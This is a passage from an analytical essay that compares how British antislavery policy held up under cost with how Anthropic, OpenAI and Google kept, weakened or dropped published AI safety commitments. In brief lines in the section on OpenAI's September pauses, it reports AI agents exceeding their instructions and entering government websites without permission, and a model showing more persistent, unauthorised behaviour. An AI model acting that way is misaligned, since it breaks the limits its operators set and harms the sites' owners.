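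Hutt also quoted an 1839 letter by Lord John Russell, who was now Prime Minister and opposed the motion. Russell had written that captives fetched ten times as much in Brazil or Cuba as in Africa, and that even the whole British navy could scarcely stop so profitable a trade. When naval officers claimed credit for a temporary fall in the trade around 1840, Hutt compared them to a sexton who thinks people come to church because of the way he rings the bell.

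Later research supports much of what Hutt said about the patrols' results. The economists Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan assembled archival data for *The Long Campaign* (2025). According to Marginal Revolution's summary, they found that the patrols reduced the trade only modestly at best, and that the large fall came after Brazil passed its 1850 law. By mid-century, nearly 80 per cent of transatlantic slave voyages were made under Brazilian or Portuguese flags.

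Gwee and Tan also analysed the votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology was the main reason MPs supported them. Marginal Revolution takes this to mean that moral principle kept Britain in the campaign. The historian Richard Huzzey provides a further check in *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain* (2010). He compared how 331 MPs voted on Hutt's motion and on the sugar duties two months later:

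| Vote on the sugar duties | For keeping the patrols | For ending the patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 155 | 44 |
| Protection for colonial sugar | 45 | 87 |

More than three-quarters of the free traders voted to keep the patrols, compared with about a third of the protectionists. Hostility to slavery alone does not easily explain this difference, because the free traders were also voting to let in slave-grown sugar. Party loyalty probably explains some of it, since the government supported both free trade and the patrols. Some protectionists also had a material motive to keep the patrols: West Indian planters wanted the navy to cut off their rivals' supply of workers, and Hutt told the Commons that he did not expect their votes. MPs' ideology may well have mattered more than their financial interests, but it probably included more than a moral objection to slavery.

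### Cheap sugar in 1846

Parliament had already shown that its commitment was limited. In 1841 the abolitionists and Peel saved the duties that kept out slave-grown sugar, but in 1846 Russell's new Whig government persuaded Parliament to equalise duties on foreign and colonial sugar. Kaufmann and Pape call this the one occasion when a mass movement mobilised against the abolitionists' demands and won.

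By the late 1840s slavers were taking more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, about 50% more than the annual average shipped across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. Kaufmann and Pape attribute the increase largely to the new British market for Cuban and Brazilian sugar. British consumers were now helping to fund the slave trade while their navy tried to stop it. Bishop Samuel Wilberforce, son of the abolitionist William Wilberforce, summed up the objection in the title of a pamphlet, *Cheap Sugar Means Cheap Slaves*.

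Huzzey describes a conflict between two antislavery beliefs that had previously coexisted, disputing the usual view that free trade simply defeated antislavery. Some people thought free workers were more productive than slaves, so open competition would eventually ruin slave owners. In 1846 the Colonial Secretary, Lord Grey, predicted that free trade in sugar would be the most likely way to end the slave trade. Others accepted that slavery could be very profitable and believed that God, rather than the market, would punish it.

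The rise in slave exports counted against Grey's prediction, at least in the short run. But his argument had allowed MPs to vote for cheap sugar without giving up their opposition to slavery, since they had changed their minds only about what that opposition required.

### Portugal, Brazil and other countries' flags

The patrols' greatest difficulty was often legal. During the war with Napoleon, Britain had the right to search neutral ships, and its courts condemned dozens of foreign slave ships. That right ended with the war, and the same courts began to reject such captures. A slave trader could then escape the navy by flying the flag of a country that did not allow searches.

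Britain used threats, moral arguments and cash payments to obtain treaties with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands in 1817. Each treaty let each navy search the other country's ships and set up courts with judges from both countries. Martinez counts more than 600 cases in these courts and nearly 80,000 people freed. In the busiest years, a fifth or a sixth of the ships in the Atlantic slave trade were brought before the courts. Others escaped because they had no captives aboard when the navy stopped them, or because they had switched to a French or American flag.

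Russell's figures help explain why these losses did not end the trade. If a captive's price rose tenfold across the Atlantic, a merchant who lost one cargo in five still took in eight times what he had spent on captives. Ships, crews, insurance and deaths at sea would have reduced that margin considerably, but evidently not enough to drive traders out of business.

A ban that applied only to Britain therefore moved much of the trade to other carriers and plantations. Mulhern's *After 1833. British Entanglement with Brazilian Slavery* shows that British individuals and companies continued to own and invest in slaves in Brazil long after Parliament had freed those in the colonies.

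Britain began to use force to close these gaps. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Portuguese slave ships and bring them before British courts, on what Martinez considers a strained reading of the treaties. Portugal protested and war seemed possible, but in 1842 Portugal signed a stricter treaty, and trade under its flag fell sharply. Parliament passed a similar Act against Brazilian ships in 1845. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours, burned slave ships and exchanged fire with a fort. Brazil passed an effective law against the trade that September, and by 1853 almost no slaves were arriving.

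Historians disagree about why Brazil gave way. According to Needell's *The Abolition of the Brazilian Slave Trade in 1850* (2002), Leslie Bethell credited British pressure, while later writers pointed to slaveholders' fear of revolt and of yellow fever. Needell questions these later explanations. The timing supports Bethell, because Brazil had ignored its promises for two decades but acted within months of the raids. Martinez thinks force was the catalyst but Brazil's isolation also mattered. One leading politician told the legislature that no other nation was still outside the treaty system, and asked, "Can we resist the torrent? I think not."

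Britain's coercion of Brazil also helps explain why two assessments of the campaign differ so much. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain's direct efforts with eliminating about 80 per cent of the slave trade, a figure that appears to include the closure of the Brazilian and Cuban markets under British pressure. Gwee and Tan's more modest assessment concerns what the patrols achieved at sea.

Britain could not treat every country this way. It backed down in 1841 when the United States objected to British officers checking ships flying the American flag, and again in 1858 after searches in Cuban waters. The United States agreed to mutual searches only in 1862, when Lincoln's government was at war with the slaveholding South. British pressure also caused resentment in France, where abolitionists had to distance themselves from their British allies.

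### How France restored slavery

France abolished slavery by decree in February 1794, but no mass movement there had demanded it. Brissot, the founder of the French antislavery society, had died on the guillotine about three months earlier. The decree never took effect in Martinique, because British forces captured the island that spring and let the planters keep their slaves.

Napoleon took power in 1799. Peace with Britain in 1802 returned Martinique to France and let French troops cross the Atlantic safely. That May, a new law kept slavery in the recovered colonies and reopened the slave trade. French soldiers then forced the people of Guadeloupe back into slavery after eight years of freedom. Louis Delgrès, an officer who led the resistance, blew himself up with several hundred followers rather than surrender.

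The same attempt to restore slavery failed in Saint-Domingue. News from Guadeloupe convinced many people that the French meant to enslave them again, and they defeated an army that yellow fever had already weakened. Their military strength saved abolition there. The freed people of Guadeloupe were fewer and less well armed, and the abolition decree's backers in Paris had lost power and could not protect them. France did not free its remaining slaves until 1848, after another revolution.

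British abolitionists never faced a change of regime like this. Parliament kept sitting, both main parties came to support the campaign, and slave owners accepted compensation. Britain's record is therefore good evidence that an antislavery policy could survive rising costs and changes of government, but weaker evidence that it could have survived a dictator.

### Forced labour after abolition

Governments have also brought back forced labour without calling it slavery. The Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 ended slavery in the United States "except as a punishment for crime". Southern states then used laws against vagrancy and other minor offences to arrest Black people, and leased convicts to mines, railways and plantations. A company that leased a worker had less reason than a slave owner to keep him alive, since it could lease another. Alabama, the last state to lease out its convicts, stopped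 in 1928. Landowners also forced people to work off debts, although Congress had outlawed the practice in 1867.

The last part of Seymour Drescher's history *Abolition* (2009), titled "Reversion", turns to Europe. In the summer of 1944, more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war were working in Germany, most of them under compulsion. By comparison, the United States had about four million slaves in 1860. In the Soviet Union, some 18 million people passed through labour camps and colonies between 1930 and 1953, while slavers put about 12.5 million Africans on ships across the Atlantic in three and a half centuries. These comparisons are only about scale. Soviet prisoners usually had fixed sentences, and forced labour was not hereditary in either state, unlike American slavery.

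The behaviour of people who broke the norm against slavery suggests that it survived as a standard even when they violated it. Southern officials called convict leasing punishment. Soviet officials described their camps as places of correction and denied foreign accusations of slave labour. People who disguise what they are doing usually expect others to condemn it. The norm could also help victims of forced labour. In 1911 the US Supreme Court used the Thirteenth Amendment to strike down an Alabama law that let employers hold workers through debt.

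The Nazi case is harder to explain this way. The regime openly ranked peoples by supposed racial worth, and Germans could see foreign forced labourers in their towns and factories. Inside Germany the norm against slavery had largely failed, and only military defeat restored it. The Nuremberg tribunal then sentenced Fritz Sauckel, who ran the labour programme, to death. The victors could agree that slavery was a crime even though the Soviet Union, which had a judge on the tribunal, still held more than a million people in camps and was practising something close to slavery.

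For people in the camps, it made little difference that their government still condemned slavery in principle. Many of the philosophers whom Klenk and colleagues review insist that a moral revolution requires a change in conduct as well as opinion. By that standard, these cases are serious failures, but the beliefs behind them differed. Germany's rulers rejected the equal worth of human beings, while officials in the American South and the Soviet Union mostly claimed that the rule against slavery did not apply to what they were doing.

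### How norms spread and decay

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink offered a general account of how norms grow in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They divide the process into three stages:

1. **Emergence.** Committed campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, persuade some states to adopt a new standard.
2. **Cascade.** After a tipping point, which they put at roughly a third of states, others adopt it quickly because they want legitimacy and esteem.
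3. **Internalisation.** People come to take the norm for granted, and laws, professions and official routines support it.

The Brazilian politician who felt unable to resist the torrent was describing something like a cascade, although British warships had helped to create it. Britain's Slave Trade Department looks like an early form of internalisation. This account of norms fits the start of the British campaign less well if Kaufmann and Pape are right that foreign campaigners had little influence on British policy. It is also better at explaining how norms gain acceptance than how they lose it.

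In *Norm Regress* (2009), Ryder McKeown uses the ban on torture as his main example to argue that a powerful state can reverse a norm's acceptance by challenging it, even after people have stopped questioning it. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argue in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012) that a violation threatens a norm most when nobody punishes it and others commit it too.

The United States ratified the United Nations convention against torture in 1994. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) held suspects in secret prisons, where it subjected some to waterboarding, which simulates drowning, and kept others awake for days. A Justice Department memo of August 2002 allowed for such methods by defining physical pain as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. President George W. Bush could then say that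 the United States did not torture. In 2014 a Senate committee reported that the CIA had held at least 119 people and used what the agency called enhanced interrogation on at least 39 of them.

McKeown saw these events as the slow death of the norm against torture, but later developments only partly support him. The Justice Department withdrew the memo in 2004 after it leaked, President Barack Obama banned the methods in 2009, and Congress wrote limits on interrogation into law in 2015. In 2017 President Donald Trump said he thought torture worked but would defer to his defence secretary, who disagreed. However, no official went to prison for authorising the programme, so a future government has less reason to fear the consequences of reviving it. The norm's partial recovery depended on laws and institutions as well as moral disapproval.

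### What might happen to AI developers' rules

These histories suggest that a developer under commercial pressure is more likely to reinterpret a safety rule than to renounce it. It could raise the level of ability that counts as dangerous, or accept weaker evidence that a safeguard works, while keeping a published policy under the same name. An observer who checks only whether the policy exists would miss this, much as someone who read only the Thirteenth Amendment could have missed convict leasing.

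A permanent safety team might protect a rule as the Slave Trade Department did, by making it part of somebody's daily work. But the department served ministers who had to answer to Parliament and voters. A safety team usually answers to the managers who want to release the model, and those managers can reorganise or close the team.

Even a developer that kept its rule might only send customers to its competitors. Britain had a partial remedy because its navy could force Portugal and Brazil to change their policies. No developer has that power over its competitors. A government could require every company selling in its market to follow the same rule, but it might have as much trouble with a powerful foreign state as Britain had with the United States.

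## What AI developers did when their safety rules became costly

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became the first AI developer to publish a policy naming abilities that would require it to stop work on a model. Since then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each had to choose between a published safety rule and a sale, a contract or a lead over competitors. Their choices are a first test of three inferences from the history of abolition: that rules do not last once they become expensive, that companies reinterpret rules more often than they renounce them, and that a rule lasts longer when breaking it would damage a company's reputation.

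In each case below, the company had published a commitment, and keeping it came to threaten revenue, a contract or a lead over rivals. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) recounts how, in the first half of 2026, Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public and later released it. This section excludes that well-known episode because it involved a decision about one model, not a standing rule. A rule counts as kept if the company followed it, weakened if it stayed in force but required less, replaced if a different kind of rule took its place, and dropped if nothing comparable did.

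| Commitment | Original wording | What it threatened | What the company did, and why | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google on weapons, 2018 | Not to pursue "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose" is injuring people | Military contracts | Removed the pledge in February 2025, citing global competition and national security | Dropped |
| OpenAI on safety research, 2023 | "20% of the compute we've secured to date" | Computing power that its products also needed | Disbanded the team in May 2024, saying other groups would carry on its work | Dropped |
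| OpenAI on releases, 2023 | Only models rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards "can be deployed" | Its position if a rival released a riskier model | Gave itself permission in April 2025 to adjust its requirements in that case, because the risk would already have changed | Weakened |
| Anthropic on pausing, 2023 | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Its lead, if rivals did not pause too | Turned much of the rule into advice for the industry in February 2026, arguing that a lone pause could make the world less safe | Replaced |
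| Anthropic on military use | No mass surveillance of Americans and no fully autonomous weapons (paraphrased) | A Pentagon contract and other federal business | Refused in February 2026 to lift the limits, on grounds of conscience and reliability | Kept |
| OpenAI on "Critical" abilities | To halt development until it had suitable safeguards (paraphrased) | Time on its next models | Slowed work in August 2026, saying its standards had to stay ahead of the risks | Kept |

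Six cases at three companies cannot show how often safety rules fail. Companies announce policy changes but rarely announce that they followed an existing policy at a loss, so the table may make the companies look less reliable than they are. The table also misses breaches that nobody noticed, which would bias it the other way.

### Two early pledges

Google wrote its weapons pledge in June 2018, after employees objected to its work on drone footage for the Pentagon. The pledge had some effect at first. That October Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the required government certifications. By the end of 2024 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all opened their models to military work. When Google removed the pledge two months later,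 Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and his colleague James Manyika wrote that democracies should lead in AI and companies should help support national security. Under the new principles, Google promises only to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google did not keep its pledge, even though it earns most of its money from advertising. That counts against the idea, suggested by Williams's argument, that a company with other sources of income can more easily afford restraint. Google may have cared less about the contracts on offer than about being shut out of a market its competitors had entered.

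OpenAI's pledge of computing power failed sooner. In July 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI had never published a schedule for providing the computing power, so it could give the team too little for years before outsiders could prove it had broken the pledge.

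### Rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its equivalent of a responsible scaling policy. A clause OpenAI added in April 2025 allows it to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI alone decides whether it has met these conditions.

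Anthropic had put a similar exception into its Responsible Scaling Policy and broadened it with each major version. Williams and Freund trace the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Each exception appeared in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise to pause was binding. Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting that impression.

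The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for models with abilities such as helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that it managed this alone and at reasonable cost, and that the policy had led it to build better filters against requests for help with such weapons.

Several smaller changes, each of which may have had a good technical reason, had already made the policy easier to satisfy. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in 2024 that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would no longer automatically trigger stricter safeguards, only more testing. It also extended the longest interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval forced its teams to put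 frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. In May 2025, about a week before activating ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders.

### The revision of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and split the company's promises into two groups. Anthropic would keep the first group, which includes maintaining its ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals did. The more ambitious promises became recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it.

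One reason Anthropic gave was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that governments had done less than it hoped, and that no single company could provide some of the security it had envisaged for later models. The RAND research institute called the highest level of security "currently not possible" in a report. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

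The policy itself relies mainly on the argument about competition. Under this argument, if one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise because of consequences it expected but had not yet faced, so nobody can know whether it would have paused.

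In return Anthropic promised to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it described as public goals and not hard commitments. It also made three promises that depend on its competitors:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
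- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does.
- If one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could bear, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

These promises are stricter than they may look, because the first two require a delay. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether they apply. If a developer in a close race is unsure of its rivals' safeguards, it could go a long time without meeting the conditions.

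The revision also raised the threshold at which extra duties begin. Previously, they began when a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. They now begin when a model could compress two years of AI progress into one, which had been Anthropic's working definition of the next level up. The company no longer promises to explain, at the lower threshold, how it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

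Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They argue that the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model was dangerous, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. Their main fears are that other developers will weaken their commitments too without adopting the new reports, and that Anthropic still largely assesses itself. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely reacted more harshly, believing it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded that no developer's safety promises are worth anything.

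Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust that elects most of the board's members. Anthropic issued four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026.

### The Pentagon dispute

Two days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic refused to give up a different rule, which barred the US Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In July 2025 the company had signed an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a deadline of 27 February and threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems.

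Amodei replied on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience" agree, arguing that today's models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

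The contract's maximum value was less than 2 per cent of the $11.5 billion or more that Anthropic earned in the second quarter of 2026 alone. But the designation put far more revenue at risk, because Anthropic also sells to defence contractors. Anthropic knew of the threat before it refused. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have looked for wording it could accept.

In the same week, Anthropic loosened a rule that might have burdened it later and kept one that was about to cost it money. One reason may be that losing government customers would reduce its income, whereas a long pause could end its place among the leading developers, which it regards as the source of its influence. The rules also differed in clarity, since everyone could see whether Anthropic had allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for surveillance, but even its own scientists could not say with confidence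 whether a model had passed a biological threshold.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" abilities, the highest danger level in its safety framework, in a forthcoming model called Astra. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point to work out further safeguards, and this was the company's first such pause. OpenAI read its rule strictly, acting on the possibility that Astra had reached the threshold without waiting for proof.

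OpenAI described two separate measures on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. According to the passage quoted by Constellation Research, the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind "remains on hold", though smaller-scale training continued. Some headlines merged the two measures into a single pause of a major training run. OpenAI called the largest run "planned", which suggests that the company postponed it rather than interrupting it.

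The slowdown came when investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth, 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese outlet Yicai. OpenAI's revenue had risen by 18 per cent to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, far below Anthropic's, and its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring its models more closely during training took about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models themselves.

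However, the delay to Astra was short. Altman said at the time that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra, and Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use led it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. On the day it confirmed the pause, OpenAI also said it would rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI followed the rule the first time it applied, but the rule may be different by the time another model raises the same concern.

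Outsiders also could not check the explanation. Some online commenters whom 刘 cites suspected that a developer could blame safety for a training run that was going badly, which would be hard to tell from real caution without access to the company's records. Rivals did not treat the pause as an example to follow either. Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

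In September, OpenAI slowed down again, pausing training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without permission. On 28 September it held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in finishing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so OpenAI had something to gain from appearing careful, but it would still have had to give up sales of a finished model.

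### Anthropic's decisions of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced three further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The first was to delay pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data, for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the security of Anthropic's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible fear of one prompted the decision, in a passage reproduced in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according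 to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim is to make sure safeguards keep up with development. The pause has no fixed end date, and of the three measures it threatens revenue most directly, because a model that customers cannot use earns little.

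Finally, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research more capable ones. Amodei presented this as an experiment and a small first step towards a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. In the same essay, he recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its competitors had to do the same.

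The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate how much difference these measures would make. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports these median results from its model:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
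| 60- to 90-day wait, required from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

If the estimate is right, postponing a run by six weeks delays the arrival of dangerous abilities by only a few days, about 5 to 7 per cent of the original delay. Anthropic's staff can keep improving methods in the meantime, and the postponed run can use whatever they find. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect, and his longer-range figures are highly uncertain.

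This estimate measures time, whereas Anthropic said it wanted better security and alignment. Six weeks of work on preventing model theft could be very valuable even if it did not delay the arrival of anything dangerous. But the estimate is relevant to how much Anthropic gave up. If the delay barely slows its progress towards more capable models, the company loses less of its lead than "six weeks" suggests, and the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic will accept a large loss.

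Readers of StanislavKrym's post disagreed about the delay. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would spend the delay on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that lying in such a public statement would be risky because an employee would probably expose it. A third, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that OpenAI's problems that autumn had slowed it by about as much, which would mean Anthropic lost little ground to its closest rival.

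None of the November measures belongs in the table of tested rules yet. Amodei said Anthropic had recently decided to require the higher standard for training, so the company adopted the rule and accepted its downsides at the same time.

### The argument over restraint by one company

Developers defend these limits on their promises by arguing that if one of them stops, others may go ahead. Amodei considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely. He hopes instead for a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that careful practices are possible and others copy them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in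 the practice. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

Dearnaley put rough numbers on the case against one company stopping alone. Suppose a company believes that AI has an 80 per cent chance of turning out well if the company stays ahead, and a 60 per cent chance if a competitor takes over. By its own estimate, stopping would lower the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points.

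That calculation assumes that competitors would carry on exactly as before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a pause had a chance *r* of persuading them to slow down too, and that a shared slowdown would raise the odds of a good outcome to 95 per cent. Stopping would then be the better choice if

0.95*r* + 0.6(1 − *r*) > 0.8

which requires *r* to be more than about 57 per cent. A company that thinks its example carries little weight should keep going, while one that thinks it carries a lot should stop. Amodei's account of the Race to the Top makes his company's example sound powerful, but his case against pausing needs it to be fairly weak. He could reply that rivals will copy a filter or a security measure far more readily than a halt, which is probably true.

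Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly objects that by competing for the lead, Anthropic encourages others to build powerful AI faster as well as more carefully, and he considers even its best practices far from adequate. He adds that Amodei admits the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in front. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and sometimes has less choice than it appears to. Lifland and his colleagues go further and want developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a joint agreement. If China refused, they would have developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to it.

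The probabilities also come from the people with the most to gain. On Elizabeth Anderson's account, they are likely to overrate the benefits of staying ahead. But the companies are right that rivals can take over what one of them gives up. Cuban and Brazilian planters did so after 1807, and OpenAI had an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's refusal.

Both companies now say they want shared limits. Siddiqui reports that Altman had already discussed the idea of a pause coordinated with rival developers at a staff meeting in September, though agreement looked difficult. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) sarcastically wished that someone were in a position to do something about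 the pace of AI progress.

### How far companies have met their commitments

The cases above all made news, so studies that check many companies against the same list give a better sense of ordinary compliance. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 of the signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). On average the companies earned a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of them scored zero.

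Wang and her colleagues could score only what companies had made public. A company that scored zero on security may therefore have protected its model weights without disclosing how, which would be sensible up to a point. The study measures the share of commitments that outsiders can confirm companies kept, which is probably lower than the share they actually kept.

Another set of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, is easier to check. There, 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework with thresholds for severe risk, and four more joined later. By March 2026, more than a year after the February 2025 deadline, Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks, including Anthropic, or about three-fifths of the signatories. Publishing a framework costs a company little, and the count doesn't show whether a company would follow one at a loss.

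Companies can also delay meeting a commitment by redefining what triggers it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, although the public could already use it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises.

### The predictions from abolition

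The best-supported prediction is that developers would sooner reinterpret a rule than renounce it. Anthropic raised a threshold and narrowed a security standard but kept the policy's name, OpenAI added an exception to its framework, and Google called a public release experimental. The main counterexample is Google's weapons pledge, which the company dropped, perhaps because the wording left so little room for reinterpretation. A company can change a vague rule a little at a time without having to remove it in public, as it would a clear one.

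Economic interest explains less than the four failures in the table suggest. It fits OpenAI's broken promise of computing power and the clauses about rivals. But Google gave up a pledge it could easily afford, Anthropic risked federal business to keep its limits on military use, and OpenAI slowed down while investors were complaining about its growth. Companies seem to protect their position relative to rivals more than their current income. The 14-day wait fits this pattern, since Anthropic would accept a much longer one if it applied to everyone.

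The evidence on reputation is mixed. Amodei's story about recruits fits Brown's idea of moral capital, since other companies want the standing that a good practice brings. But retreating from a rule seems to have harmed Anthropic little. It lost the trust of many close observers in February 2026, yet by the end of July it was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year, according to 刘. Its customers either did not notice the change or did not mind. No one had the power to expel it, as Quaker meetings did with members who kept slaves.

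Developers have kept two of their rules under pressure, but neither for long. Britain patrolled the Atlantic for six decades, whereas OpenAI launched Astra within five weeks of announcing that it would slow the model down. Anthropic must next decide in January 2027 whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. It has started working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees, so people without a stake in the decision may be able to see how Anthropic makes it.

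## Laws, staff, customers and rivals as pressures on AI developers

The outside evaluators at Anthropic can observe the company deciding whether to train its next model, but they cannot overrule it. In Britain, a minister who wanted to end antislavery policy needed a majority in Parliament and risked losing votes by trying. Some laws now limit AI developers in a similar way. Their employees, customers and competitors also affect how easily they can drop a safety rule.

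### Laws already passed

Three American states and the European Union have made some of the developers' voluntary practices compulsory.

| Law | Main duties for frontier developers | What repeal would take |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | A majority in the legislature and the governor's signature, or a federal law that overrides it |
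| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | The same |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce the gravest risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft | A proposal from the European Commission, then approval by the European Parliament and most member governments |

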